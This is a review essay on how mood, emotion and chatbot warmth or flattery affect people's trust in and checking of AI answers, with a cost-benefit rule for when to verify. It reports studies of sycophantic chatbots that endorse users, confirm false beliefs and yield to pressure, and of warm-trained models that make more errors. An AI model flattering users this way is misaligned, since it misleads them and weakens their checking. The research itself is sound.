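In *Affective Processes in Human–Automation Interactions*, Merritt (2011) had participants watch video clips chosen to put them in a good or bad mood, then screen X-ray images with help from a fictitious automated system. At five points during the task, Merritt measured how much participants trusted, liked and relied on the system, and how accurate they thought it and they themselves were.

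Happier participants trusted and liked the system more throughout the task, whereas the effect faded in the experiment that Kraus and colleagues cite. Liking was the only measure that significantly predicted reliance early on, but trust predicted it later. Participants' estimates of the system's accuracy had no significant direct effect on reliance at any point, although they could have influenced it through trust.

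This order makes sense because participants had no record to judge the system by at the start, so they had little to go on besides how much they liked it. However, Merritt manipulated people's moods, not their liking for the system. People may have liked the system because they already found it useful to follow, so the evidence that liking affected reliance is weaker than the evidence that mood affected liking.

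Merritt suggested that liking a new system may be the key to relying on it appropriately, and that designers could increase liking by putting users in a good mood. This would help if people were rejecting a system that performed better than they did. But if the system were often wrong, a good mood would lead to more mistakes, because it would probably make people rely more on right and wrong answers alike.

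Merritt's measures also don't show whether happy people checked the system less. An earlier thesis on the same kind of task, Drzakowski's *The Effects of Person and Machine Characteristics on Operator Use and Monitoring* (2005), argued that operators make two separate decisions about a machine, whether to use it and whether to monitor it for errors. A doctor can go wrong by ignoring a good diagnostic program, and a pilot by using the autopilot and not noticing that it has failed.

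In Drzakowski's experiment, 253 undergraduates looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage and could use an automatic screener. Their trust in the screener and their feelings towards it had significant effects on use and monitoring. The wish to reduce mental effort had no significant effect, which is some evidence against the idea that people use machines mainly to save effort. But the experiment measured feelings about the screener, which can differ from the mood a person brings to the task.

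### A later test finds no effect

*Emotional Tides in the Sea of Automation* (Shirase, 2026), a doctoral dissertation supervised by Merritt, was defended in March 2026, fifteen years after Merritt's experiment. It again used an X-ray screening aid, but tested five specific emotions: happiness, interest, anger, sadness and fear. Testing them separately made sense because even two unpleasant emotions, such as anger and fear, might affect trust differently. Anger tends to go with certainty and with blaming others, while fear goes with uncertainty.

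Shirase managed to induce some of the emotions but found no significant relationship between emotions and either trust in the aid or reliance on it. People's propensity to trust, a stable trait, did strongly predict their initial trust.

The two studies are hard to reconcile. Some of Shirase's inductions worked, so the result can't be explained by nobody feeling anything. The study could still have missed a small effect. If both studies had the same number of participants, each of Shirase's five emotion groups would be less than half the size of each of Merritt's two mood groups, making differences harder to detect. Merritt's contrast between good and bad moods may also have been stronger than the contrasts between Shirase's emotions.

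People may also have changed. Automated aids were probably more novel in 2011, whereas many people in 2026 have used AI often enough to have a settled opinion of it. If so, the affect infusion model would predict a weaker effect of mood. Shirase's finding about propensity to trust would also fit, since people would start from their settled opinions. Neither study tested this explanation, and Merritt's result could also have been a chance finding or an overestimate.

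The conflict leaves the link between mood and trust uncertain. It casts less doubt on Merritt's other finding, that liking and trust predict reliance, because people can like a machine for reasons other than mood, including how it behaves. Shirase's result also doesn't imply that trusting people rely on machines more. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that previous studies found that propensity to trust does not predict reliance on AI assistance.

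Later research also suggests that the kind of trust matters. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with a conversational AI, only trust in the AI's competence significantly predicted reliance, and the evidence was modest (p = 0.040). A good mood that makes people feel warmer towards a chatbot may not change how much they rely on it unless the mood also makes the chatbot seem more competent.

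### Anxious drivers

In a car, a mood may be harder to separate from a reasonable fear of the machine. Kraus and colleagues had 47 people answer questionnaires about their personality and current feelings, drive a simulator with an automated mode for about five minutes, and then rate their trust in the system. Those who had been more anxious before the drive trusted the system less, with a correlation of −0.40.

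A correlation of that size means anxiety accounted for about 16 per cent of the variation in trust. With so few drivers, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.13 and −0.62. Kraus and colleagues also measured general positive and negative mood, and neither was significantly related to trust (correlations of 0.23 and −0.11). They concluded that anxiety predicts trust better than general mood does. That may be right, but the sample is too small to be sure that the correlations really differ.

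Kraus and colleagues did not make anyone anxious, so something else could explain why more anxious drivers trusted the car less. Drivers with higher self-esteem were both less anxious and more trusting. Kraus and colleagues suggest that low self-esteem makes people anxious about a new system, and that this anxiety then lowers their trust. But people who think well of themselves may give more favourable ratings on all questionnaires of this kind, including the one about the car.

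The study could not show how much anxious drivers rely on automation or check it, because the experimenters told everyone when to switch it on and a repeated beep prompted drivers to put their hands on the wheel and look at the road. Anxious people might watch an automated car more closely, which would be useful if it failed. They might also refuse to use a car that drove better than they did.

### Angry and happy drivers

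Zieger and colleagues did try to change how drivers felt. They asked 48 people to write for 12 minutes about something that had made them happy, something that had made them angry, or what they had done the day before. Each person then took two simulated drives in an automated car. On each drive, a small robot beside them described events on the road and sometimes asked them to take over. One robot was always right, while the other got a third of its information wrong.

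| | Angry | Happy | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust in the automation** | 4.97 | 4.61 | 4.75 |
| **Cognitive trust** | 4.68 | 4.38 | 4.62 |
| **Affective trust** | 2.13 | 2.69 | 2.27 |
| **Average compliance count** | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.23 |
| **Awareness of the driving situation** | 72.0% | 52.0% | 71.1% |

Despite the study's title, the three groups did not differ significantly on any of the trust scales, including affective trust. The title's claim rests on individual items on the affective trust scale. Happy drivers with the reliable robot, for example, agreed more than some other groups that they and the robot had made an emotional investment in their working relationship. Angry drivers agreed less than the others that they would feel a sense of loss without the robot. Zieger and colleagues tested many items and scales, so one or two such differences could easily have arisen by chance.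 Emotion also had no significant effect on how often drivers complied with the robots.

The only significant difference in the table is in awareness. At set points, the experimenters paused the simulation and asked drivers what they could see, what was happening and what would happen next. Happy drivers scored about 20 percentage points lower than the others. This test is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring checking, because a driver who hasn't noticed what is on the road can't tell whether the robot has described it correctly. The lower scores, without any increase in trust, also fit Schwarz's claim that a good mood makes people less attentive to detail.

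Writing about a happy memory didn't make the drivers much happier. Their happiness rose only from 3.93 to 4.40 on a seven-point scale, which was not statistically significant, while writing about an angry memory raised anger from 1.06 to 3.13. With only 16 people in each group, the happy group may also have included more inattentive drivers by chance. The result justifies a larger study, but it is weak evidence that happiness makes people careless.

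### Emotion before AI advice

More recent experiments have induced emotions in people before an AI system advised them, although these systems gave a set recommendation instead of holding an open-ended conversation. *Influence of prior and task generated emotions on XAI explanation retention* (Richter, Schütze and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 students, who spent five minutes recalling either a frightening or a happy event. An on-screen robot then estimated how willing each student was to take risks and explained how their answers to a questionnaire had affected the estimate. Frightened and happy students remembered about the same number of factors from the explanation.

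Because of a programming error, the robot explained one factor wrongly to most of the students. When the researchers later asked which way each factor had pushed the estimate, 12 of the 15 frightened students (80 per cent) gave the robot's wrong version, compared with 4 of the 9 happy ones (44 per cent). This is weak evidence that fear made people accept the error, because a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The question was also about how the robot had reached its estimate, so a student who repeated the wrong explanation may have remembered it accurately without believing it.

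*Human Factors in XAI* (Lammert, 2025), a dissertation of six papers, concentrates on reliance. In most of its experiments, people chose how much risk to take in a lottery, received a recommendation from an AI system and then chose again. One of these experiments compared people with different levels of arousal, or how stirred up they felt. Those with high arousal followed the advice more when it came with a short explanation than when it came with none, and those with low arousal did the opposite. Whether people's feelings were pleasant or unpleasant had no consistent effect. This finding fits poorly with the idea of mood as information, which depends on whether people feel good or bad.

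In the last experiment, Lammert made every participant angry before the AI gave its advice. Participants followed the advice more when it came with an explanation. They also followed it more if they had earlier read an instruction to stay neutral and approach the task analytically. Because there was no calm group for comparison, the experiment can't show whether anger itself raises or lowers reliance.

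Lammert also found that trust and reliance can move in opposite directions. In an experiment that did not induce emotions, people were more likely to follow advice that came with a short explanation than advice without one. But among people who followed the advice, those given no explanation reported more trust.

Paderborn University's *Between excitement and composure* describes a 2026 experiment by Kirsten Thommes, Lammert and Maurice Pape in which 73 people imagined situations meant to put them in different emotional states, then worked on a task that was either solvable or impossible. The researchers measured arousal partly by heart rate. People with high or low arousal followed AI recommendations more than people with moderate arousal did. If this pattern is real, it might help explain Shirase's result, because anger, which is highly arousing, and sadness, which is less so, could lead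 to similar levels of reliance. But with 73 people divided among three levels of arousal, there were few at each level, and the finding needs to be replicated.

The researchers suggest that moderately aroused people scrutinise the recommendations more critically. But people may follow less advice without examining it more closely. The two are especially hard to tell apart with lotteries, because the best choice depends on how much risk a person wants to take, and often no answer is wrong.

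*The Decision to Verify*, the chatbot study in which most participants used a fact-checking tool, offers a better model. It separately recorded trust, agreement with the chatbot and the web pages people visited, on questions where the chatbot could be right or wrong. If researchers put people in a good or bad mood before a task like that, they could see whether happy people open fewer sources, and whether they accept more wrong answers as a result.

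## Do warm or flattering chatbots make people check less?

How people feel while reading an answer also depends on how the chatbot talks to them. A warm chatbot has a friendly tone, whatever it says. A flattering one tends to agree with users, praise them and avoid contradicting them, which researchers call sycophancy. Flattery can therefore change the content of an answer as well as its tone. Warmth or flattery could make people like a chatbot, and in Merritt's X-ray experiment, liking the machine predicted relying on it early on. But someone can like a chatbot and still look up what it says, and few experiments have recorded whether people do.

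### A warm chatbot and a record of visited pages

One that did is *The Decision to Verify*, by Mert Yazan, Frederik Situmeang and Suzan Verberne. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and showed a chatbot's answer beside each one. Three of the answers, chosen at random, were wrong. Some participants had a neutral chatbot, while others had a warm one that began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. The warm answers were rewritten versions of the neutral ones, so only the style differed. Participants could ask the chatbot follow-up questions, click a button for a Google search or open any other page, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

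The table compares the warm chatbot with the neutral one. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference, and the ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals based on the study's standard errors.

| | Odds ratio, warm against neutral | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreed with a wrong answer** | 2.05 | 1.08 to 3.92 |
| **Agreed with a right answer** | 1.93 | 0.97 to 3.84 |
| **Found the right answer when the chatbot was wrong** | 0.75 | 0.42 to 1.35 |
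| **Opened an ordinary web page** | 0.55 | 0.10 to 3.11 |
| **Opened another AI source** | 1.27 | 0.28 to 5.75 |

The first row means that a typical participant had about a 35 per cent chance of agreeing with a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot and a 53 per cent chance with the warm one. Warmth had a significant effect only when the chatbot was wrong (p = 0.030), which Yazan and colleagues emphasise, but the effect was almost as large when it was right and only just missed significance (p = 0.057). The results therefore don't show that warmth increases agreement with wrong answers in particular. It may make people agree more in general, but that is also uncertain, because the effect across all answers was not significant (p = 0.077).

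When the warm chatbot was wrong, it didn't clearly make people's answers less accurate. Each question had four options, so some people who accepted its wrong answer might otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer.

The study found no significant effect of warmth on checking, but it could easily have missed a large one. The warm chatbot might have cut the odds of opening a web page to a tenth or tripled them. The estimate is imprecise because most participants did the same thing for every question, which left little variation for measuring an effect. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 for none.

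### Trust and the habit of checking

Trust in chatbots predicted checking much better than the chatbot's manner did. Compared with people of average trust, those one standard deviation higher had about one fifteenth the odds of opening an ordinary web page and about a third the odds of opening another AI source. Yazan and colleagues conclude that people's existing attitudes drive the decision to check. But participants rated their trust after the task, as in Shaw and Nave's experiments, so those who checked and found wrong answers may have trusted chatbots less as a result.

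When participants explained how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 said they checked under certain conditions, often because an answer sounded wrong. Yet people were no more likely to open a web page when the answer was wrong than when it was right (odds ratio 1.02). They opened pages more often when they thought the question was difficult for a chatbot, but this belief also led them to reject right answers.

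### Why searching the web did not help

People who opened a larger number of ordinary web pages were no more accurate, probably in large part because of the questions. Yazan and colleagues picked topics on which sources disagree, and made the chatbot's wrong answer the most common misleading one in the search results. One question was which animals, other than primates, were the first shown to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants. The elephant study came five years later but became more famous, and several sources list elephants as first. Someone who opened one of those pages to check the chatbot would have found the same wrong answer.

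Yazan and colleagues suggest that participants often stopped at the first source that agreed with the chatbot. The number of pages people open is also a poor measure of how well they check, because they may open more when they can't find a clear answer.

Consulting other AI sources, such as another chatbot or an AI summary in a search engine, did predict accuracy. In a further analysis by Yazan and colleagues, people who generally consulted more AI sources were more accurate than other people, but individuals were no more accurate on the questions for which they consulted more AI sources than usual. Something else about these people, such as how much effort they made, may explain their better results. This casts doubt on the researchers' own explanation, that AI tools can combine many sources efficiently, and on their suggestion to use these tools to verify answers.

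People who consulted other AI sources were also more accurate when the chatbot was right (p = 0.019), but there was no clear link when it was wrong (p = 0.329). Consulting them may have reassured people about right answers more than it helped them catch wrong ones.

### How warmth could raise agreement without reducing checking

People decide whether to look something up before they decide what to believe, and warmth might affect only the second decision. Suppose two people get the question about mirrors and both open one page that says dolphins and another that says elephants. They have checked the same amount, but the one with the friendly chatbot may be more inclined to accept its answer. Warmth could also affect what people believe when they never check, since they still choose between the chatbot's answer and their own hunch.

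Yazan and colleagues argue that when the chatbot is wrong, other sources contradict it, leaving the user uncertain, and its warmth then nudges the user towards its answer without the user noticing. Only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining their decisions, and four of them counted it against the chatbot.

The data fit this explanation but give it little support. The researchers recorded which pages people opened, but not what they read or how uncertain it made them. If contradictions were the cause, warmth should matter less when the chatbot is right, but its effect was about the same whether the chatbot was right or wrong. A better test would be whether warmth affects people who found a page contradicting the chatbot more than people who opened no pages.

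The analysis also adjusted for trust, confidence and how difficult people thought each question was for the chatbot, all of which participants reported after seeing its answers. If warmth raises agreement partly by making people trust the chatbot more, adjusting for trust could hide part of warmth's effect.

The experiment may also have made people check more than usual. Most people who started the survey left when they learned about the browser extension. Those who stayed knew that researchers were recording their visits, and they had a search button on every page. Participants also rated the two chatbots fairly close in warmth, with the neutral one at 4.78 out of 7 and the warm one at 5.66.

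### Flattery, trust and certainty

Flattery has had larger and more consistent effects on how people feel about a chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that, across 11 language models, AI endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often than people did. They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a response that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

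In that third experiment, people with the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than people whose chatbot told them they were wrong. They also trusted the chatbot's ability and its integrity more, by a little over 0.4 points each, and were 0.6 points more willing to use it again. Some participants described flattering chatbots as objective or honest. The experiment had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so the difference in trust may come partly from a dislike of criticism.

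Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, report three experiments in which 3,285 people discussed political topics such as gun control with chatbots. People enjoyed flattering chatbots more than disagreeable ones and chose them more often. They also saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. A control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*).

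Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that talking to a flattering chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. These changes are modest, though they came from a single short conversation. A chatbot with no special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme.

The third of these experiments tested two parts of flattery separately. Some chatbots gave facts that supported or challenged the person's view, while others only expressed agreement or disagreement. Rathje and colleagues found that validation made the conversation enjoyable, but the one-sided facts made people more certain and more extreme. If certainty stops people from checking, a dry answer that mentions only supporting evidence could do more harm than a gushing one.

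Neither team reports measuring whether people checked the chatbot's answers. Checking would have been hard to define in Cheng's experiments, because nobody can look up who was right in a quarrel. The closest equivalent might be asking a friend or the other person.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports a more relevant experiment, on how people test their own ideas. It used a version of a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. In the original, people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a rule and try to discover it by proposing other sequences. Many guess that the numbers must rise by two and try only sequences that fit that guess, so they never find out that any rising sequence follows the rule.

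In the new version, 557 people got help from a chatbot. Both an ordinary chatbot and one designed to confirm people's guesses made them more confident but less likely to discover the rule. People who saw unbiased examples discovered it about five times as often. Flattery may therefore make checking less effective without making people check less, because someone who asks a chatbot to test an idea may see only evidence in its favour and still feel they have checked it.

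### Training a chatbot to be warm

Yazan's warm and neutral chatbots gave the same answers, but in practice warmth may also affect accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, using five language models from 2024, including GPT-4o. They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations, had a model rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping the facts the same, and trained the five models on the rewritten responses. They compared the original and warm models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

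| | Extra errors in the warm versions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| **Plain questions** | 7.4 |
| **The user expresses sadness** | 11.9 |
| **The user states a false belief** | 11.0 |
| **The user states a false belief and expresses emotion** | 12.1 |
| **The user expresses admiration for the model or defers to it** | 5.2 |

The original models were wrong between 4 and 35 per cent of the time, depending on the task, so an extra 7.4 points is a lot. Training in general doesn't seem to have caused the extra errors, because when Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same responses, these did about as well as the originals or better. Most of the warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so developers who used only those tests might not notice the extra errors.

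The results for false beliefs matter for people like Anna, who had already thought of "10 cents" before she asked about the bat and ball. If she mentions her guess, a warm model is more likely to confirm it, which gives her even less reason to do the sum. Someone who asks only what year a bridge opened gives the model no opinion to agree with.

If warmth leads a chatbot to make more errors and people to accept more of them, the two effects could add up. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 answers in 100 wrong, and a warm version gets 27 wrong. If people accept 35 per cent of the first chatbot's wrong answers and 53 per cent of the warm version's, as in Yazan's experiment, they will accept about 7 wrong answers from the first and 14 from the second. These figures come from different models and questions, so the calculation is only a rough illustration.

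Warm models need not be less accurate. Instructing models to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects on accuracy than training them to be warm. Ibrahim and colleagues are unsure how far their results apply to commercial chatbots, whose developers may use more sophisticated training. They suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training models on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists.

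### When warmth and flattery don't work

A friendly manner does not always win people over. In one of their experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately from flattery. Whether a response sounded warm or machine-like had no significant effect on how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. Yazan and colleagues cite a study by Xiao and colleagues in which warmth did not make people more accepting of chatbots. But they also cite one in which people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its guidance was worse.

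People may also already get enough flattery from ordinary chatbots. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions on tasks such as investing money and forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot, some discussed it with a more flattering one, and some did not use a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made them slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

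The more flattering chatbot reduced this benefit. People also found it less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again (p < 0.10). Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery from a chatbot and discount it, so flattery would mislead them mainly when there is more of it than they expect. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than less frequent users did.

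These findings don't necessarily conflict with Cheng's, because the two teams made different comparisons. Cheng's participants preferred a flattering chatbot to one that criticised them, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann's preferred an ordinary chatbot to one that flattered them more. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) made both comparisons. In two studies, 398 people discussed policy questions with a chatbot or got its feedback on their emails. Each person used one of four versions of the same model: an ordinary one, two flattering ones and one told to put accuracy before agreement.

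People rated the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. They did not rate the flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. But the accuracy-first version was the most reliable in separate tests in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. It was right 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the ordinary version and 8.7 per cent for the most flattering one. Neither study's task involved catching factual errors, and each study had only about 50 people per version, so small differences in the ratings could have gone unnoticed.

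If people distrust chatbots that contradict them, they may check an answer because they dislike it rather than because it is likely to be wrong. They would then be least likely to check a flattering chatbot when it repeats their own mistakes. None of these experiments tested this. Researchers could easily do so by asking people factual questions, then recording which pages they open after a chatbot agrees or disagrees with their answers.

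Distrusting AI may not protect people much either. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the response and others that a person had. People trusted the response less when they thought an AI had written it, but flattery affected their judgment of the dispute about as much either way.

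## When is checking worth it, and can a feeling tell us?

Someone who looked up every answer a chatbot gave would accept fewer wrong ones, but could easily spend more time checking than the chatbot had saved. One respondent quoted in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) complained that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI". Others said they checked when a task was consequential or when something in the answer seemed off. Both are sensible reasons, and a simple rule shows how much each should count.

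### The checking rule

A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance the answer is wrong, d is the chance a check would find the error, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and c is the cost of the check, including the value of the person's time. The left side is the expected gain from checking.

Suppose a chatbot gets 2 per cent of questions of a certain kind wrong, a check finds 80 per cent of errors, an uncaught error costs $100, and a check takes $2 worth of time. The expected gain from checking is 0.02 × 0.8 × $100, or $1.60, which is less than $2, so checking isn't worth it. It would be worth it if the chance of an error were above 2.5 per cent, or if an uncaught error cost more than $125. Errors cost more in a consequential task, and an answer that seems off may be more likely to be wrong.

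People may easily overlook d. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing patient messages drafted by AI caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If d is 30 per cent, the expected gain in the example falls to 60 cents, and checking is worth it only when p is above 6.7 per cent. d may have been even lower for the question about animals and mirrors, because several websites repeated the chatbot's mistake. Taken literally, the rule implies that people who check badly should check less, but finding a better way to check would often help them more.

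*The Checking Problem* (2026) argues that for AI in regulated firms, the time it takes to check an answer can matter more than the error rate. Software that copies details out of a document is worth using even if someone checks everything, because comparing the details with the original is quick. A tool that makes judgments isn't worth using if checking a judgment takes nearly as long as making it. But quicker checks aren't necessarily more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new display for reviewing the work of AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. People found errors faster with the display and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

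Under the rule, a person either checks or doesn't. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a person who also chooses how long to check. In one example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to repair, but wastes 600 minutes if missed. Checking is worth it when the AI is wrong more than about 0.85 per cent of the time. The rule gives the same threshold if applied to the first moments of checking, when a person has about a one in five chance per minute of finding an error that is there.

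Lijo's model also estimates how much time people lose by misjudging p. If the AI is wrong more than about 8.5 per cent of the time, someone who believes it errs a tenth as often as it does spends about 12 minutes less on each task. But they miss more errors, which take time to deal with later, so they lose about 33 minutes overall. Someone who believes the AI errs ten times as often as it does loses only about 7 minutes, by checking too long. A feeling that makes people too trusting could therefore waste more time than one that makes them too suspicious.

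### Adding a feeling to the rule

A feeling can change p if it is more common after wrong answers than after right ones. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The figures for feelings in the next example are invented.

Suppose a person gets 1,000 answers from the same chatbot, 20 of them wrong. The person feels relief after 80 per cent of the right answers and 90 per cent of the wrong ones. Relief therefore follows 784 right answers and 18 wrong ones, so an answer followed by relief has an 18 in 802, or 2.2 per cent, chance of being wrong. The expected gain from checking rises from $1.60 to $1.80, still less than the $2 cost.

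Now suppose the person feels uneasy after 10 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, or 98 right answers and 8 wrong ones. An answer that makes the person uneasy then has an 8 in 106 chance of being wrong, or 7.5 per cent. The expected gain from checking it is $6.04, so checking is worth it.

In this example, a feeling makes a check worthwhile only if it is at least 1.26 times as common after wrong answers as after right ones. Unease is four times as common after wrong answers, while relief is only 1.125 times as common. Relief follows far more of the wrong answers than unease does, but it also follows nearly as large a share of the right answers as of the wrong ones.

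The table compares four ways of handling the 1,000 answers. The net gain is $100 for each error found minus $2 for each check.

| | Checks | Errors found | Errors missed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Check nothing** | 0 | 0 | 20 | $0 |
| **Check everything** | 1,000 | 16 | 4 | −$400 |
| **Check after relief** | 802 | 14.4 | 5.6 | −$164 |
| **Check after unease** | 106 | 6.4 | 13.6 | $428 |

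Checking the answers that cause unease gives the best result, although it misses about two thirds of the errors. Most of the missed errors cause no unease, so the person has no reason to check those answers.

A feeling should change the decision only when the case for checking is fairly close. If an error cost $1,000 instead of $100, checking would be worth almost $11 even for answers that caused no unease, so feeling calm would be no reason to skip it. If an error cost $10, checking would be worth only 60 cents even for answers that caused unease. Someone who decided based only on unease would check too many trivial answers and too few important ones.

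### A sign that one is about to skip a check

A feeling can be evidence about the person as well as about the answer. In the example, relief is almost useless for judging whether an answer is wrong, but it could still help someone notice that they are about to skip a check.

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about the dose of a medicine, and an error would cost $1,000. A check is worth $16 to her and costs $2, so she loses $14 on average each time she skips it. If she tends to close the window as soon as she feels relieved, noticing the relief could prompt her to ask whether she has decided the check isn't worth it or has just stopped. Noticing it could help even if she felt relief equally often after right and wrong answers.

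The evidence that people stop checking when they feel certain is stronger than the evidence that they stop when they feel relieved, so treating relief as a sign that one is about to skip a check rests on a hypothesis. Even if the hypothesis is right, that sign is a reason to check only when the check is worthwhile. Someone who feels relieved to get the date of a bridge, and needs it only for a pub quiz, can reasonably stop there. People still have to estimate how much an error would matter and how much time and effort the check would take, and relief doesn't help with either.

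Relief may also be too common to be a useful cue to check. If it follows eight or nine answers in ten, someone who responds to it will stop to think after nearly every answer. The woman could protect herself just as well by always looking up doses, whatever she feels. Watching for relief would be more useful to people who have no such habit, or who feel strong relief only occasionally. They would also have to notice the feeling before moving on, and only trials of self-monitoring can show whether people do.

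### How much confidence reveals

Researchers have seldom measured unease or relief after individual AI answers, but they have often measured confidence. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave had 450 people rate how sure they were of each answer to the trick puzzles. When the chatbot was available, answers rated ten points higher on a 100-point confidence scale had 22 per cent higher odds of being right. That is the difference, for example, between a 50 per cent chance of being right and a 55 per cent chance.

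Yet people felt about equally sure when the chatbot gave right answers and when it gave wrong ones (p = 0.68), although they solved 74.4 per cent of the puzzles when it was right and only 37.7 per cent when it was wrong. The comparison includes puzzles for which people never opened the chat, which would have reduced any difference in confidence.

These two findings are compatible because the 22 per cent figure compares answers given under the same conditions, including whether the chatbot was right. Confidence may have reflected how hard a puzzle was, or whether the person had worked it out. Someone with time to check one answer should therefore have picked the one they felt least sure of, but they could not have used their confidence to tell whether the chatbot was right on a particular puzzle.

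Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, found something similar when people could check an answer by watching a video. They asked 917 people questions about short videos and gave some an AI assistant with access to the videos. For one group, the assistant was helpful for two rounds and then gave wrong answers in the third. In that round, people who had not watched the relevant part of the video got about 20 per cent of the questions right. Those who had watched it did only 5 to 9 percentage points worse than people without an assistant.

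Confidence averaged around 4.5 out of 5 throughout the experiment, and it hardly differed between people with a helpful assistant, a deceptive one or none. People were slightly less sure when they had not watched the relevant part. Their confidence was therefore a weak sign of whether they had checked and almost no sign of whether the assistant was right. People chose whether to watch, so those who did may also have been more careful in other ways.

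### From confidence to a decision

Researchers often compare such signals using the AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that a person felt surer of a randomly chosen right answer than of a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and a value of 1 means the person felt surer of every right answer than of any wrong one.

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (2024) reports two experiments in which people worked on 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. In the second, 245 people used ChatGPT and 207 worked alone, and both groups expected a bonus for estimating their own scores accurately. Using ChatGPT raised the average score from 9.7 to 13.3, but both groups overestimated their scores by almost four problems. On average, people with ChatGPT thought they had solved 17.1, and people without it thought they had solved 13.6.

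The average AUC was 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without it, so AI did not noticeably change how well people could tell their right answers from their wrong ones. But people using ChatGPT were more confident overall. Their confidence averaged 82.6 out of 100 on wrong answers, compared with 77.6 on right answers for people working alone. Someone used to checking whenever they felt less than 80 per cent sure would therefore check much less after starting to use AI, even though they were no better at sensing which answers were wrong.

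*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports higher values, with an average AUC of 0.70 for people in its AI-only group and 0.75 for those in its no-AI group. Chance alone could easily produce the differences between its five groups. Feelings therefore seem more informative on some tasks than on others, but neither study found clear evidence that AI made them less informative.

In these studies, people rated their own final answers. Steyvers and colleagues instead asked people to judge the AI's answers, which is closer to deciding whether to check a chatbot. With ordinary explanations, people's average AUC was 0.59 to 0.60. The language models' internal confidence, which people couldn't see, reached 0.75 to 0.78. In a later experiment with long explanations, people's average AUC was only 0.54, but the researchers had also varied how sure the explanations sounded regardless of the model's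 actual confidence, which probably misled people.

The next table applies the checking rule to these figures, again for a chatbot that is wrong 2 per cent of the time. In this example, a person checks the answers they feel least sure of, with the cut-off set so that they check 10 per cent of the right answers. The results are approximate because they depend on the assumption that confidence follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers.

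| | AUC | Share of wrong answers checked | Expected gain per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People judging AI answers with long explanations** | 0.54 | 13% | $2.02 |
| **People judging AI answers with ordinary explanations** | 0.59 | 17% | $2.66 |
| **People judging their own answers after using AI** | 0.62 | 20% | $3.10 |
| **Language models judging their own answers** | 0.75 | 37% | $5.64 |

The invented unease, which followed 40 per cent of wrong answers, would have an AUC of about 0.77, roughly as good as the language models' own confidence and much better than people's confidence in either kind of judgment. Even so, all the gains in the table exceed the $2 cost, though the lowest by only 2 cents. A weak feeling of doubt can be worth acting on when the decision is close, but a person who checks only when they feel doubt will miss most errors.

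These estimates may be too generous, because errors were much more common in the experiments than in the example. About a third of the answers to the logic problems were wrong, as were a third to a half of the answers Steyvers and colleagues used. When an AI is wrong only 2 per cent of the time, the remaining errors may be especially hard to sense.

Models' own confidence is also an imperfect guide to which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) distinguishes whether confidence matches a model's overall error rate from whether it separates right answers from wrong ones. The paper puts the AUC, a measure of that separation, at between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, a model that cut its error rate from 25 to 5 per cent by withholding uncertain answers would also withhold more than half of its right answers.

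### Explanations and missing steps

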